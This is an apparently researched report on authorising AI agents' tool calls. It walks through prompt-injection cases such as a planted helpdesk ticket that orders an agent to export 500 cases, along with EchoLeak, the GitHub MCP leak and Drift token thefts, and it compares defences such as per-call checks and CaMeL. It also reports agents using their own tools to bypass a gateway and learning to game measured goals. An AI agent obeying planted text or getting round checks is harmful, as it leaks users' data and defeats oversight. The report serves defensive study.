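Stronger credentials solve only part of this. A proof-of-possession token works only if the caller also holds a secret key, so a thief can't use a copied token alone. But an agent that has followed planted text still holds the key, so its calls still pass that check. Rich Authorization Requests, a newer extension to OAuth, lets an application request permission for one specific transaction, and that request could in principle name case 7031. Surapani and colleagues think the token's format is less of an unsolved problem than turning an instruction like "triage these tickets" into limits a computer can enforce.

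The origin of the text matters because the agent needs permission to use the helpdesk, and the helpdesk also contains text written by strangers. Whoever decides whether to allow the agent's next call must therefore consider both what the worker authorised the agent to do and what text led it to propose the call.

### Confused deputies and planted instructions

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define the confused deputy as a condition on permissions. Let R be the set of permissions in a system, each written as a pair naming who may access what. An agent becomes a confused deputy when it carries out an authenticated user's request for a resource and

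(user, resource) ∉ R, while (agent, resource) ∈ R.

An agent may have a right to a resource that its user does not. In one example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee cannot open the personnel database, but the agent can, because it also does administrative work. The agent should act with the employee's permissions instead of its own.

Hardy's compiler meets this condition, since it had the right to change the billing file and the user did not. Meta's support assistant comes close, but the formal definition assumes an authenticated user. The thieves had no right to other people's Instagram accounts, but they had not logged in as anyone.

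Checking the user's own permissions before each call, the remedy the definition suggests, does not always prevent a leak. Microsoft 365 Copilot already searched only the material that the employee could open, yet in the EchoLeak demonstration a planted email still made it leak data. The employee was allowed to read those documents but had never asked Copilot to send them to a stranger.

Siu and colleagues therefore treat indirect prompt injection as a separate failure. It occurs when an agent follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. Neither condition involves the user's permissions, so an attack can succeed even when the permission check passes.

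Both parts are necessary because an agent often should follow outside text. If a user asks a cooking assistant to follow a recipe from a website, the assistant should accept the website's instruction to bake at 350°F but not an instruction to email all the user's data to somebody. A filter that blocked every outside instruction would stop the assistant from following recipes.

The exact boundary is hard to place, and the paper is not quite consistent about it. In another example, the recipe page tells the assistant which of the user's payment cards to charge for the ingredients. Siu and colleagues call this a violation, even though buying ingredients serves the task. But their formula excuses an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task, so it would allow the payment. Calling it a violation seems closer to what a user would want. A better rule might leave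 certain choices, such as which card to charge, to the user alone.

Papers also differ on what counts as a confused deputy. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a variant of it, in which a stranger uses text to act with the user's authority. This makes sense if the stranger counts as the requester, since the agent has a right to the data and the stranger does not. Siu and colleagues instead count the user as the requester. The label matters less than the remedy it implies. Checking the user's permissions would stop the salary request but not a planted email.

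The security rules for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) use "confused deputy" more narrowly, for attacks on an MCP server that sits between a client and another company's service, where an attacker obtains a token without the user's consent. The rules require some of these servers to ask the user to consent to each new client. A server could follow this requirement correctly and still run the salary query.

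### Five hundred cases instead of one

Suppose an attacker filed case 7031. The text describes a problem with an invoice, but it also contains instructions for the agent to collect the 500 newest cases and include them in its reply. The model follows these instructions. Suppose also that the worker may open any of the company's 100,000 cases, as support staff often can.

| Call | Identity check | Scope check | Worker's own permission | Per-call check |
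|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read case 7031 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Read the 500 newest cases | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails, because the task needs only case 7031 |
| Email all 500 to the customer on case 7031 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes if it compares only the recipient |

The identity check confirms that the token is genuine and current, and that the company approved this agent. All of this is still true after the model reads the planted text.

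The call passes the scope check because the token permits reading cases. The attacker wants 500 cases, or 0.5% of those the token covers, so a daily limit of 1,000 would not stop the call either. The worker could open all 500 by hand, so the agent is not a confused deputy in the formal sense.

A per-call check compares each proposed tool call with a record of the task. When the worker clicked to answer case 7031, the company's software could have recorded that the task involved one case and one recipient. It could then have refused the request for 500 cases, which did not match that record, before the helpdesk returned any data.

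The email would be harder to stop if the agent already had the cases. The attacker is the customer on case 7031, so the reply would go to the address on file. The check would also have to examine the email's contents.

If the software creates the record of the task from the worker's click, planted text cannot change it. But if the model writes the record after reading the case, the attacker's text may lead it to record that the task needs 500 cases. Surapani and colleagues similarly warn that an access rule based on facts such as the purpose of a request may depend on information "produced by the very model it governs".

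A strict check also refuses some reasonable calls. For example, a customer might mention the same trouble in March, and the check would block the earlier case that the agent needs to understand the problem. The company could let the agent read all of that customer's cases, or ask the worker to approve each extra one. Surapani and colleagues argue that tests of such controls should count wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

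Some attacks would pass every check in the table. Suppose case 7031 also contains private notes from the company's engineers, and the planted text contains an instruction to include them in the reply. The agent reads the correct case and writes to the correct customer. Only a rule about which parts of a case may leave the company would stop the leak.

### How permitted calls add up to a leak

Suppose the company relaxes its rule so that the agent can read up to five similar cases while looking for a known solution. An attacker files 100 cases from different email addresses, and the text of each one asks for the details of five others. The agent handles each case as a separate task and stays within its limit, but the attacker gets the details of 500 cases. To prevent this, the company would need to track how much data leaves across many tasks, and might also need to recognise that one person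 filed all 100 cases.

The order of calls can matter as much as their number. In the GitHub MCP demonstration, a check that examined each call separately would have missed the leak. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "unsafe action chains" for sequences of steps that may look harmless one at a time.

Combining permitted answers can even reveal a fact that none of them contains. Database researchers have long known of tracker attacks, which do this by comparing totals. Suppose a personnel database does not disclose anyone's salary but will report the total for any group of at least ten people. One query shows that a department's 20 people earn £1,000,000 in total, and another shows that the 19 people other than the director earn £880,000. Both queries are permitted, but subtracting the second total from the first reveals that the director earns £120,000.

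An agent can do something similar without anyone planning it, because people use agents to combine information from different places. Surapani and colleagues describe a personal assistant that infers relationships by combining calendar, location, email and contact data, none of which reveals them alone. They caution that the usual database defences, such as auditing queries or adding random noise to the answers, do not transfer directly to agents, whose tools return many kinds of text. They list how to limit this accumulation among the field's main unsolved problems.

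One possible approach is to track the data instead of counting calls. Siu and colleagues propose a condition called data isolation, which lets a call send information to a destination only if every source of that information has permission to share it there. An assistant that learned one user's grocery budget could not mention it to another user, even in a later conversation. The condition would also have blocked the GitHub leak if the system knew that the text in the pull request came from a private repository, which is hard to know once a model has summarised or reworded the text. Siu and colleagues add that current tests usually erase an agent's memory between tasks and so cannot detect leaks between sessions.

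### What MCP requires, and what it leaves open

The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard is dated 28 July 2026, and the next is planned for publication on 30 March 2027.

Authorisation is optional under the current version of the Model Context Protocol. According to the protocol's *Authorization* (2026), servers that support authorisation and communicate over the web should follow rules based on OAuth. A server that communicates directly with a program on the same computer should take its credentials from that computer's settings.

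Under the web rules, the client must send a token with every request, and the server must confirm that the token was meant for it. A token for the helpdesk should therefore be useless at the payroll system. The server also must not forward the client's token to any other service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that if servers skip these precautions, attackers can reuse a legitimate token at a service it was not meant for.

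These rules prevent real attacks, but they cover only whether the token is valid and in the right place. The support agent's token would still satisfy all of them if the agent requested 500 cases. The ban on forwarding tokens also means a server needs a separate token for any service behind it. Unless that second token also identifies the worker, the service holding the data may be able to identify only the server making the call.

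The standard does let a server refuse a call based on its arguments and context, and specify which additional scopes the call needs. A helpdesk could, for example, require a special scope for reading more than ten cases at once. The request for 500 cases would then fail unless somebody approved that scope.

But approved scopes tend to accumulate. When a client requests additional permission, the standard advises it to also request its earlier scopes again, so that it does not lose access it needs for other work. If the worker approved a bulk export on Monday for an annual report, the agent might still be able to make one on Thursday while answering case 7031. This saves users from approving the same things repeatedly, but it makes it harder to limit access to a single task.

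The rules for tools are less specific. Model Context Protocol requires every server to "implement proper access controls" but doesn't define "proper". A tool call must contain the tool's name and technical details such as the protocol version and what the client software can do, and it normally includes arguments. It doesn't have to include the user's task or the text that prompted the call. A company that controls both the host and the server could add this information, but an unrelated server would not be able to interpret it.

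MCP tools can also carry labels, called annotations, that indicate properties such as whether a tool only reads data or can delete it. Model Context Protocol (2026) stresses that these are hints rather than enforcement, because an untrustworthy server can label a destructive tool as read-only. Even an accurate label is not enough to decide whether a call should be allowed, since the danger of an email search depends on which other tools the agent has in the same session. GitHub and OpenAI have jointly proposed labels for trust and sensitivity, which could help a host detect that a conversation contains both private data and text from strangers, and then apply stricter approval rules.

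The July version did make individual requests easier to check. Earlier versions relied on a session, so a server might have to piece together information from several messages. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, wrote that there had been no "clean way" to decide whether a specific call from a specific agent for a specific user was authorised, and presented the removal of sessions as the solution. Each request now carries its own credential and details, which helps a server check the agent and the user. The change does not add the reason for the call, so the support agent's request would still lack it.

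Much of the work therefore falls to the companies that build with MCP. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* reports that the July version moved important security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and operators. The US National Security Agency had already warned in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that agents create risks that established defences do not adequately address, although authentication and authorisation are still necessary. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* notes that, according to the specification, MCP could not enforce consent, privacy or tool safety at the protocol level.

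This division of labour makes sense because a common standard cannot specify in advance that a support agent needs one case while an agent preparing an annual report needs all 100,000. But it could provide a standard way to convey such limits. Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges in its August roadmap that authorisation in MCP still assumes a person approving access in a browser, while more and more callers are agents acting for absent users. It plans a standard way for servers to recognise agents, and for agents to delegate narrower authority to their helpers. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that these relationships may span several systems and organisations, which would all have to interpret the limits the same way.

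### Complete mediation and least privilege

In a 1975 paper on protecting information in computer systems, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the two principles behind a per-call check: least privilege and complete mediation. Complete mediation means that a system checks every access to every object.

Whether a server that validates a token on every request provides complete mediation depends on what counts as an object. If the object is the whole helpdesk, the server checks every access to it. But if each case is a separate object, an agent could read 500 cases and pass a correct token check each time without any check establishing that it should see that particular case. Surapani and colleagues apply the principle at this finer level and argue that someone should decide whether to allow each call when it is made, instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start.

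Saltzer and Schroeder also advised caution about reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because a person's authority may have changed since. An OAuth token stores such a result. Suppose the worker closes case 7031 at 10:00 and the agent's token expires at 11:00. For an hour, the agent can still read cases although it no longer has a task that requires it. A shorter token lifetime would reduce this period, but a token that expires too early interrupts legitimate work. Surapani and colleagues add that a call that was reasonable as the first step of a task may be wrong as the fiftieth.

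One part of MCP's guidance follows the same principle. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, can give the client an identifier for it. For servers that authenticate their callers, the guidance describes this identifier as "a name, not a capability" and recommends checking the caller's authorisation every time it is used. In Hardy's remedy, by contrast, holding the reference was itself the permission. Either approach can work, but if the identifier is an ordinary name and the server doesn't check authorisation, anyone who learns it can open somebody else's basket.

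Least privilege can apply to more than the agent's token. The company could hide tools the current job does not need, restrict the cases and recipients each call may name, and remove sensitive fields before the model sees a result. If the agent passes work to a helper, the helper should receive only the access its part requires. These limits reduce the harm an agent can do when a per-call check fails.

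The check is also hard to place, because it needs enough information and must be impossible to bypass. A check in software close to the model can take the user's request into account, but an attacker may be able to reach the tool without going through that software, as the Drift intruder did. A check at the service that holds the data is much harder to bypass, but that service often receives only the credential and the call. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks at several points.

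### Is this just excess privilege under a new name?

A sceptic could reply that security engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. The company gave the support agent too much access, to 100,000 cases when it needed one. A thief could do just as much harm with an accounting program that had the same token. Surapani and colleagues concede that none of the principles they rely on is new.

This objection is largely right about stolen credentials. At Cloudflare, an administrator could have removed Drift's access to support cases permanently without affecting the chatbot. Nobody would have had to examine individual calls or know anything about language models.

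The support agent is harder to restrict because it may eventually need everything it can read. If it answers 400 cases a day on 250 working days a year, it will work through all 100,000 cases in a year. An administrator who reviewed its access at year's end would find that it had used every permission. Yet each task required only one case, and the agent could read the other 99,999 as well. Any fixed set of permissions that covers the year's work is therefore too broad for a single task.

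Conventional programs can have broad access too, but their code restricts how they use it. A billing program that can read every account still follows the same few steps each night, and engineers can inspect those steps in advance. An agent's steps can depend on text it has just read, so the old problem of excess privilege is harder to solve by setting permissions once.

Removing excess access would not have helped with Meta's assistant or the fake Postmark tool either, because both products needed the permissions that enabled the harm. They lacked rules about whose password the assistant could reset and which recipients the tool could add.

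Human support staff can often open all 100,000 cases as well, and companies accept the risk. But an employee who read a customer's request for 500 other people's cases would be very unlikely to send them, which suggests that the difference lies in the model.

### Would a more reliable model be enough?

On this view, the attack on case 7031 worked because the model treated a customer's text as an instruction from its employer, and focusing on authorisation distracts from that problem. If developers fixed it, the agent could safely keep its broad access, much as an employee does.

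For planted text, this is a fair account of the cause. Training does reduce how often models propose unauthorised actions, as Surapani and colleagues accept. They recommend it as a first filter, with a separate system making the final decision.

One reason to keep that separate system is that training only makes failure less likely. If a model resists 99.9% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who files 1,000 cases has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Real attempts are not independent, so the actual chance could be higher or lower. But if the software correctly enforces a rule that limits the agent to case 7031, repeated attempts do not make the rule more likely to fail.

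A separate check can also record each decision and the reason for it. When a model declines to do something, an investigator cannot easily tell whether it detected an attack or took a different approach that time. Surapani and colleagues add that developers train agents towards measurable goals that only approximate what people want, and agents sometimes learn to meet the measure while defeating its purpose. They see this as a reason to keep the final decision outside the trained part of the system.

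Perfect separation of instructions from data would still leave other attacks. A thief with a stolen token does not need the model. An employee who asks for everyone's salary is giving a genuine instruction, and the agent has to know that this employee is not allowed to see the answer. Even in case 7031, the agent should act on some of the customer's text. If the customer writes "please use the billing address from my last case", the agent has to decide whether this is a reasonable part of the task, and it cannot decide that only from knowing that a customer wrote the words.

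The objection does expose a weakness in per-call checks, however. They need a description of the task that is precise enough for software to compare calls against. That is easy to provide when a worker clicks on one case, but much harder when a manager tells an agent to "sort out the complaints from last week and let the right people know". Software would have to interpret that sentence to list the permitted cases and recipients, and the obvious tool for that is another language model. If that model sees only the manager's request, a customer cannot influence it with planted text, but it may still list the wrong cases or recipients.

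## Which controls would have stopped which incident?

The Drift thefts come close to a natural experiment, because the intruder tried stolen tokens on many companies within a few days and at least one company had a restriction that blocked the tokens. There is no such comparison for most other incidents, so we have to infer which controls would have stopped them from how the attack worked.

### Tokens that work only in the right place

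Okta had connected Drift to its Salesforce account and set Salesforce to accept requests through that connection only from approved network addresses. After learning of the thefts, Okta searched its logs and found that Salesforce had refused attempts to use Okta's stolen Drift token from an unapproved address. Okta calls the address restriction the most important control in preventing a breach.

The same intruder used a Drift token to take customers' contact details, licensing information and the text of some support cases from Zscaler, another security company. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* reports that Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons but had left the token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still depended on it.

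Okta's logs show that address limits blocked its token, though the two companies may have differed in other ways. Okta sells identity software and benefits from telling this story, but Zscaler's security chief also named address limits among the lessons he had learned. Okta reports that its controls protected it again that autumn, when attackers stole tokens from Gainsight. At Cloudflare, the intruder logged in from two addresses that Drift did not use, so address limits would very likely have worked there too.

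A more determined intruder might have got past the IP address restriction. Okta's security chief told CyberScoop that the attackers "were not persistent" and had probably run a single script against every customer. They had already been inside Drift's cloud systems, and requests sent from there might have come from an approved address.

The restriction does not make the agent less useful, but it takes work to set up. Okta had to route all its employees through a private network with fixed exit addresses, and many online services offer no way to restrict access by address. The restriction also suits a supplier like Drift, which published its addresses, better than an agent that runs on employees' laptops.

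Proof-of-possession tokens work without fixed addresses, and Okta recommends DPoP, an OAuth extension that provides such tokens. The tokens could have stopped the Drift thefts, and possibly those at Vercel and Mittwald, unless the intruder could also use each token's secret key.

Short access token lifetimes help less than they seem to, because Drift also held refresh tokens, which can be used to get new access tokens. After the theft, Cloudflare began replacing the credentials of its connected services every week. A weekly replacement at a random time would have had about a two in three chance of falling in the four and a half days or so between the intruder's first login and the main export (4.5 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.64). It would have helped only if the intruder could not take the new credential too. At Cline, replacing the long-lived publishing token with one that expired after each release would probably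 have prevented the unauthorised version. Cloud Security Alliance (2025) recommends regular reviews of connected applications and agents, which might have caught a leftover token like Zscaler's.

None of this stops planted text, because the agent makes the call itself.

### Limiting the agent to its user's rights

An agent with broad access can check each request against the permissions of the person who made it. The research collection *Agents of Chaos* (2026) shows what can happen without this check. Over two weeks, 20 researchers interacted with agents that had email, files and the ability to run commands. The agents complied with most requests from people who did not own them, refusing only those that looked openly suspicious. They disclosed 124 email records to non-owners.

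*aiAuthZ* counts seven of the collection's 11 cases as failures of identity or authorisation. Of the other four, two involved agents using up resources and two fell outside authorisation altogether. In the paper's proposed remedy, each user signs every message with a secret key, and a gateway on a separate machine verifies the signature. Every tool call must then refer to the latest verified message, and the gateway applies that user's permissions. If an attacker writes that the owner has approved a request, the gateway still applies the attacker's permissions, because the signature identifies the attacker.

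The full gateway design blocked all nine cases it was meant to cover, seven authorisation failures and two about resources. A version that checked only the tool and its arguments blocked four. In the other five, the attacker asked for something the owner could legitimately do, so a rule that ignored identity had to allow both people or block both. The same person designed the gateway, classified the cases and wrote the paper. When he rebuilt the seven authorisation cases and ran them on six models, the models attempted the harmful call in only 6 of 42 tests, and the gateway blocked all six.

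This control might have stopped GitLost and the attack on Cline if the owners had configured their agents to act with the rights of whoever wrote the issue, because a stranger could not read the private repository or run commands on Cline's build machine. It would not have stopped EchoLeak, and *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that identity checks alone do not constrain planted instructions that an agent follows under the user's own authority.

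Limiting an agent to its user's rights also causes problems when no user is logged in. Drift had to update records overnight, and Meta's assistant served people who could not log in. Giving that assistant only the rights of an anonymous visitor would have blocked both the thieves and every genuine customer.

### Fixed checks behind the tool

The Instagram thefts provide some direct evidence that checks in the service itself work, because two-factor authentication apparently kept thieves out regardless of what the assistant had done. Comparing email addresses, which Instagram did not do, would have stopped the thefts a step earlier. At Cloudflare, an equally simple rule could have denied the Drift connection access to support cases.

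*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared defences inside and outside the model. An automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models under nine set-ups, revising its approach after each failure. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was ordinary code that checked each reply before delivering it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

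Such code works best when it has an exact secret to look for, so it has much the same limits as GitHub's check for passwords and keys. Fixed checks need few resources and don't affect most of an agent's work, but they can refuse unusual customers, such as those who have lost access to their old mailbox.

Mittwald and Nx needed ordinary repairs to their software instead.

### A policy check on every call

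A general-purpose policy check sits between the agent and all its tools. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes one called the Open Agent Passport. Each agent has a signed list of permitted operations and limits, such as a maximum of $5,000 per payment. Before a call runs, software compares the tool and its arguments with that list. If the checking service is unavailable, the call fails.

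In a public test with a $5,000 bounty, attackers talked the model into breaking the rules 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, but none of 879 attempts succeeded under a restrictive one. The check took a median of 53 milliseconds. This is good evidence that software enforces a written rule more reliably than a model does. But a policy that refused every call would also have blocked every attack, so the result does not show how much useful work a restrictive policy allows. Uchibeke founded the project and works for the company behind it.

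Progent, another system of this kind, uses a language model to write the rules for each task. That model can also loosen the rules during the task, so an attacker might target it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, with a small open-weight model on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks with planted instructions.

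| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, attack on the rule-writing model | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adapted attack did no better than the standard one, but Narisetty and colleagues caution that its gentler wording may have persuaded the agent less often. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls. It may reduce task completion less on stronger models. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that Progent lowered the share of tasks completed when there was no attack by at most seven percentage points.

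A check on every tool call could have stopped Cline's agent from installing a stranger's package, if the policy did not allow installations. It could also have kept the GitHub MCP agent in one repository. The Drift intruder bypassed the agent, so the check could have helped there only if Salesforce had run it.

An agent can also bypass a check. In tests of *aiAuthZ*, agents that still had their own built-in tools used those to perform the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. The paper's strongest remedy is to keep all passwords and keys at the gateway, so that the agent cannot perform the action by another route. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, go further by running the check and keeping its logs in a part of the machine that the agent cannot alter.

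*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes rules based on everything an agent has done so far and a shared record of what other agents have accessed. These rules are meant to catch harm that builds up across several permitted calls. One such rule could bar an agent that has read private code from publishing for the rest of the task. This would have stopped the GitHub leak, but it would also prevent a developer from having the agent fix a public program using private notes.

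### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers and colleagues published in 2025, keeps strangers' text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. Applied to the support agent and case 7031, the steps would be:

1. A planning model sees only the worker's request. It writes a short program to fetch case 7031, extract the customer's question, draft an answer and email it to the address on file.
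2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. A second model reads the case and returns the question. It has no tools and cannot change the program, so planted instructions to fetch 500 cases have no effect.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each call, a policy examines the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

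The labels are necessary because the planted text can still mislead the second model about facts. For example, if a program took the recipient's address from the case text, an attacker could supply a false one. The label would show that the address came from a stranger, so the policy could block private data from being sent there.

With the right policy, CaMeL would probably have stopped both GitHub demonstrations, because the private text would have carried a label that barred it from a public page. It should also have stopped the Salesforce form attacks. Whether it would have stopped EchoLeak is less certain, because the data left through an image in Copilot's answer and the policy would have had to treat loading an image as sending data. CaMeL could not have helped at Instagram, because it trusts the user's request and the thief was the user.

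Narisetty and colleagues report that, in its original evaluation, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its intended scope succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens (the units of text a model processes) and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

Later tests confirm CaMeL's protection but suggest greater drawbacks. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL blocked every attack with its policies on, but it completed far fewer useful tasks. With the policies off, attackers succeeded in 138 of 141 tests in one category. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of five models. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL is much slower than simple filters because the programs it writes are long.

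Part of the problem is that the planning model must write code to handle a tool's results before it sees any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that the tools in two benchmarks lacked descriptions of their result formats, and that adding these descriptions was necessary for reasonable performance. They only need to be written once for each set of tools.

Requests are harder to secure when they let the text an agent reads decide what it does. When a user told a CaMeL agent to read a file and follow the file's instructions precisely, the planning model wrote a program that carried out whatever the file contained. With the policies off, an attacker could use this to take control of the agent. Data can also leak indirectly. If an outsider can make the program stop only when a private value meets some condition, they may learn that value by watching whether the next step happens.

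### Limits on where data can go

Blocking unknown destinations can stop a theft even after an attacker has taken control of an agent. But EchoLeak and the first Salesforce attack both sent data through destinations on a trusted list. Okta points out that every step of EchoLeak was authorised, including the connection to Microsoft's domains.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that an agent allowed to send email can leak private data in a message that looks plausible. The second Salesforce attack worked this way. A list of permitted recipients would have stopped it, but a sales agent has to email people it has never contacted.

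In *aiAuthZ*'s tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, a list of known payees blocked all seven payments and other calls that attackers had prompted. It also blocked one legitimate payment to someone new, which cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%. The two models had resisted these attacks without any defence, so in this test the list made the agent less useful without making it measurably safer.

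The malware in Nx sent its data to GitHub, which developers use all day, so a limit on outbound data would have had to distinguish creating a new public repository from normal work. The fake Postmark tool sent its blind copies through Postmark's own servers. A company firewall would have logged only an approved connection, though a list of permitted recipients at Postmark could have caught the extra address. In the Drift thefts, the data went from Salesforce to the intruder without passing through the agent.

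### Human approval and the Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test of when an agent needs supervision. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

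An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's last property also covers harmful changes.

Meta published the rule on 31 October 2025, about five weeks before it previewed its support assistant. The assistant read messages from strangers, had access to accounts and could reset passwords. On a plain reading of the rule, it should have been supervised, but Meta has not explained how it applied the rule to this product.

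The Rule of Two is less reliable as a guarantee. Its diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels any combination of two properties "Safe". Cline's agent seemed to have only two, but the shared cache gave an attacker a route to the publishing keys. An owner applying the rule has to consider everything the agent can reach indirectly.

Approval works only if the person approving can see the problem. They probably could have seen it in the second Salesforce attack, but they could not have seen the fake Postmark tool's blind copies. At Vercel, a person approved the dangerous access by choosing "Allow All".

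Narisetty and colleagues also warn that frequent requests cause approval fatigue and give attackers a human to deceive. They consider the deepest open problem for these defences to be tasks in which a stranger's text has to trigger an action, such as adding a meeting request to a calendar. Okta suggests asking for approval only when the stakes are high. This slows the agent less, but somebody has to decide in advance which actions are risky, and they might not have included reading a second repository.

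### How well do models and filters resist?

Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions, or put a filter in front of it that removes suspicious text. These defences would have helped most against the attack on Cline and the researchers' demonstrations. Filters are easy to add, and many perform well against a fixed list of known attacks but much worse when the attacker can adapt.

Ma and colleagues had a language model revise its attacks over six rounds, telling it only whether each attempt had worked. Against an older OpenAI model with a filter called PIGuard, the success rate rose from 0% to 28%. With another filter, DataFilter, it rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. PIGuard and a similar filter also removed text the agent needed, so it completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks.

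Other tests showed the same pattern. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, on average across several defences on one small model, fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and adaptive ones 41.8%. *MINE* (2026) presents a newer filter that let through 4.8% of adaptive attacks on short documents but 23.2% on long ones.

How much the user's request specifies also affects whether an attack succeeds. On the same OpenAI model without a defence, Ma and colleagues found that fixed attacks succeeded 43.3% of the time when the request specified everything and 87.5% when the user left the choice of action to outside text, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list". Planted text in such a list can look like one more task, so a filter has little to detect. Progent and two other systems that restrict actions kept the rate at or below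 11% for every kind of request.

Newer models are better at refusing attacks, though unevenly. *aiAuthZ* tested 15 models on eight scenarios and counted a failure if a model attempted the harmful action once in five runs. Among the models that completed all the tests, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%. Claude Fable 5 refused every attack, while the most expensive model refused half.

Attackers have also improved. In November, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reported that models resisted fewer attacks when the attacking model was more capable. One of its automated attackers succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios with 25 attempts at each.

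Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures on repeated attacks against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. In coding tests, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, attackers with a hundred attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99). The model therefore resisted some attacks consistently, but attackers who could try a hundred times still succeeded more often than not.

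Training barely reduces an agent's usefulness to its owner, so it makes sense as one layer of defence. But it does nothing against thefts like Drift's, where the attackers didn't need to deceive a model.

### What do standards and official guidance require?

In late 2026 most official work on agent authorisation is still at the draft stage. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an initial public draft that proposes a demonstration project. Comments on it closed on 2 April. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that NIST also began a wider programme in February to develop standards and guidance for agents. Neither the paper nor the programme imposes any duty on companies.

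The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has a draft on how a token could name both a user and the agent acting for that user. Such a token would help a service apply the user's rights. Attribit ID, an identity vendor, calls the draft the relevant specification for NIST's proposals.

| Document | Status | Does it require a decision on each call? |
|---|---|---|
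| OAuth 2.0 | Published standard, voluntary | No, it covers how applications get and use tokens |
| MCP, July 2026 version | Current standard, voluntary | Only in part: servers that use its web authorisation rules must check the token on every request |
| Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents | Published, voluntary | It requires "appropriate authorization" before sensitive actions, but not a particular method |
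| OWASP's lists of risks for agents and MCP | Published guidance | No, they are not binding |
| NIST concept paper | Draft | No |
| IETF draft on acting for a user | Draft | No, it concerns the contents of the token |
| Advice from the US National Security Agency and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre | Published guidance | No, it is advice |

OWASP is a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. Uchibeke notes that its 2026 list for agents includes tool misuse and abuse of identity and privileges. His paper also quotes the Agent2Agent requirement, which comes closest to a rule about individual actions. A company could satisfy that requirement in many ways, including some that would not have stopped the attack on case 7031.

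Few now dispute the need for such decisions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, states that a valid credential does not establish which actions an agent may take. But none of the documents in the table requires a company to check every call against the user's task.

### Controls against incidents

Only the second column of this table records what happened when an attacker or researcher encountered the control. The last two columns are inferences that assume the owner had configured the control sensibly. Airbyte is missing because its account of the incident does not explain the MCP server's weakness.

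| Control | Observed result | Would probably have stopped or limited (inference) | Would probably not have stopped (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived or bound tokens | An address restriction blocked Drift's token at Okta | Drift at Cloudflare and Zscaler; Cline's unauthorised release; possibly Vercel and Mittwald | Instagram; postmark-mcp; all the planted-text demonstrations |
| The user's rights instead of the agent's | Did not prevent EchoLeak | GitLost; Cline | Drift; Vercel; postmark-mcp |
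| Fixed checks in the service | Two-factor authentication kept thieves out of Instagram accounts | The remaining Instagram takeovers; the theft of Drift customers' support cases | EchoLeak; GitHub MCP |
| Policy check on every call | None in these incidents | Cline; Salesforce form attacks; GitHub MCP | Drift, unless Salesforce ran the check; Nx; postmark-mcp |
| Tracking where data came from | None in these incidents | Salesforce form attacks; GitHub MCP; GitLost; possibly EchoLeak | Drift; Instagram; postmark-mcp |
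| Limits on destinations | Failed against EchoLeak and the first Salesforce attack | The second Salesforce attack | Drift; Nx |
| Human approval | An employee approved the access used at Vercel | The second Salesforce attack; GitLost; possibly Instagram | Drift; postmark-mcp |
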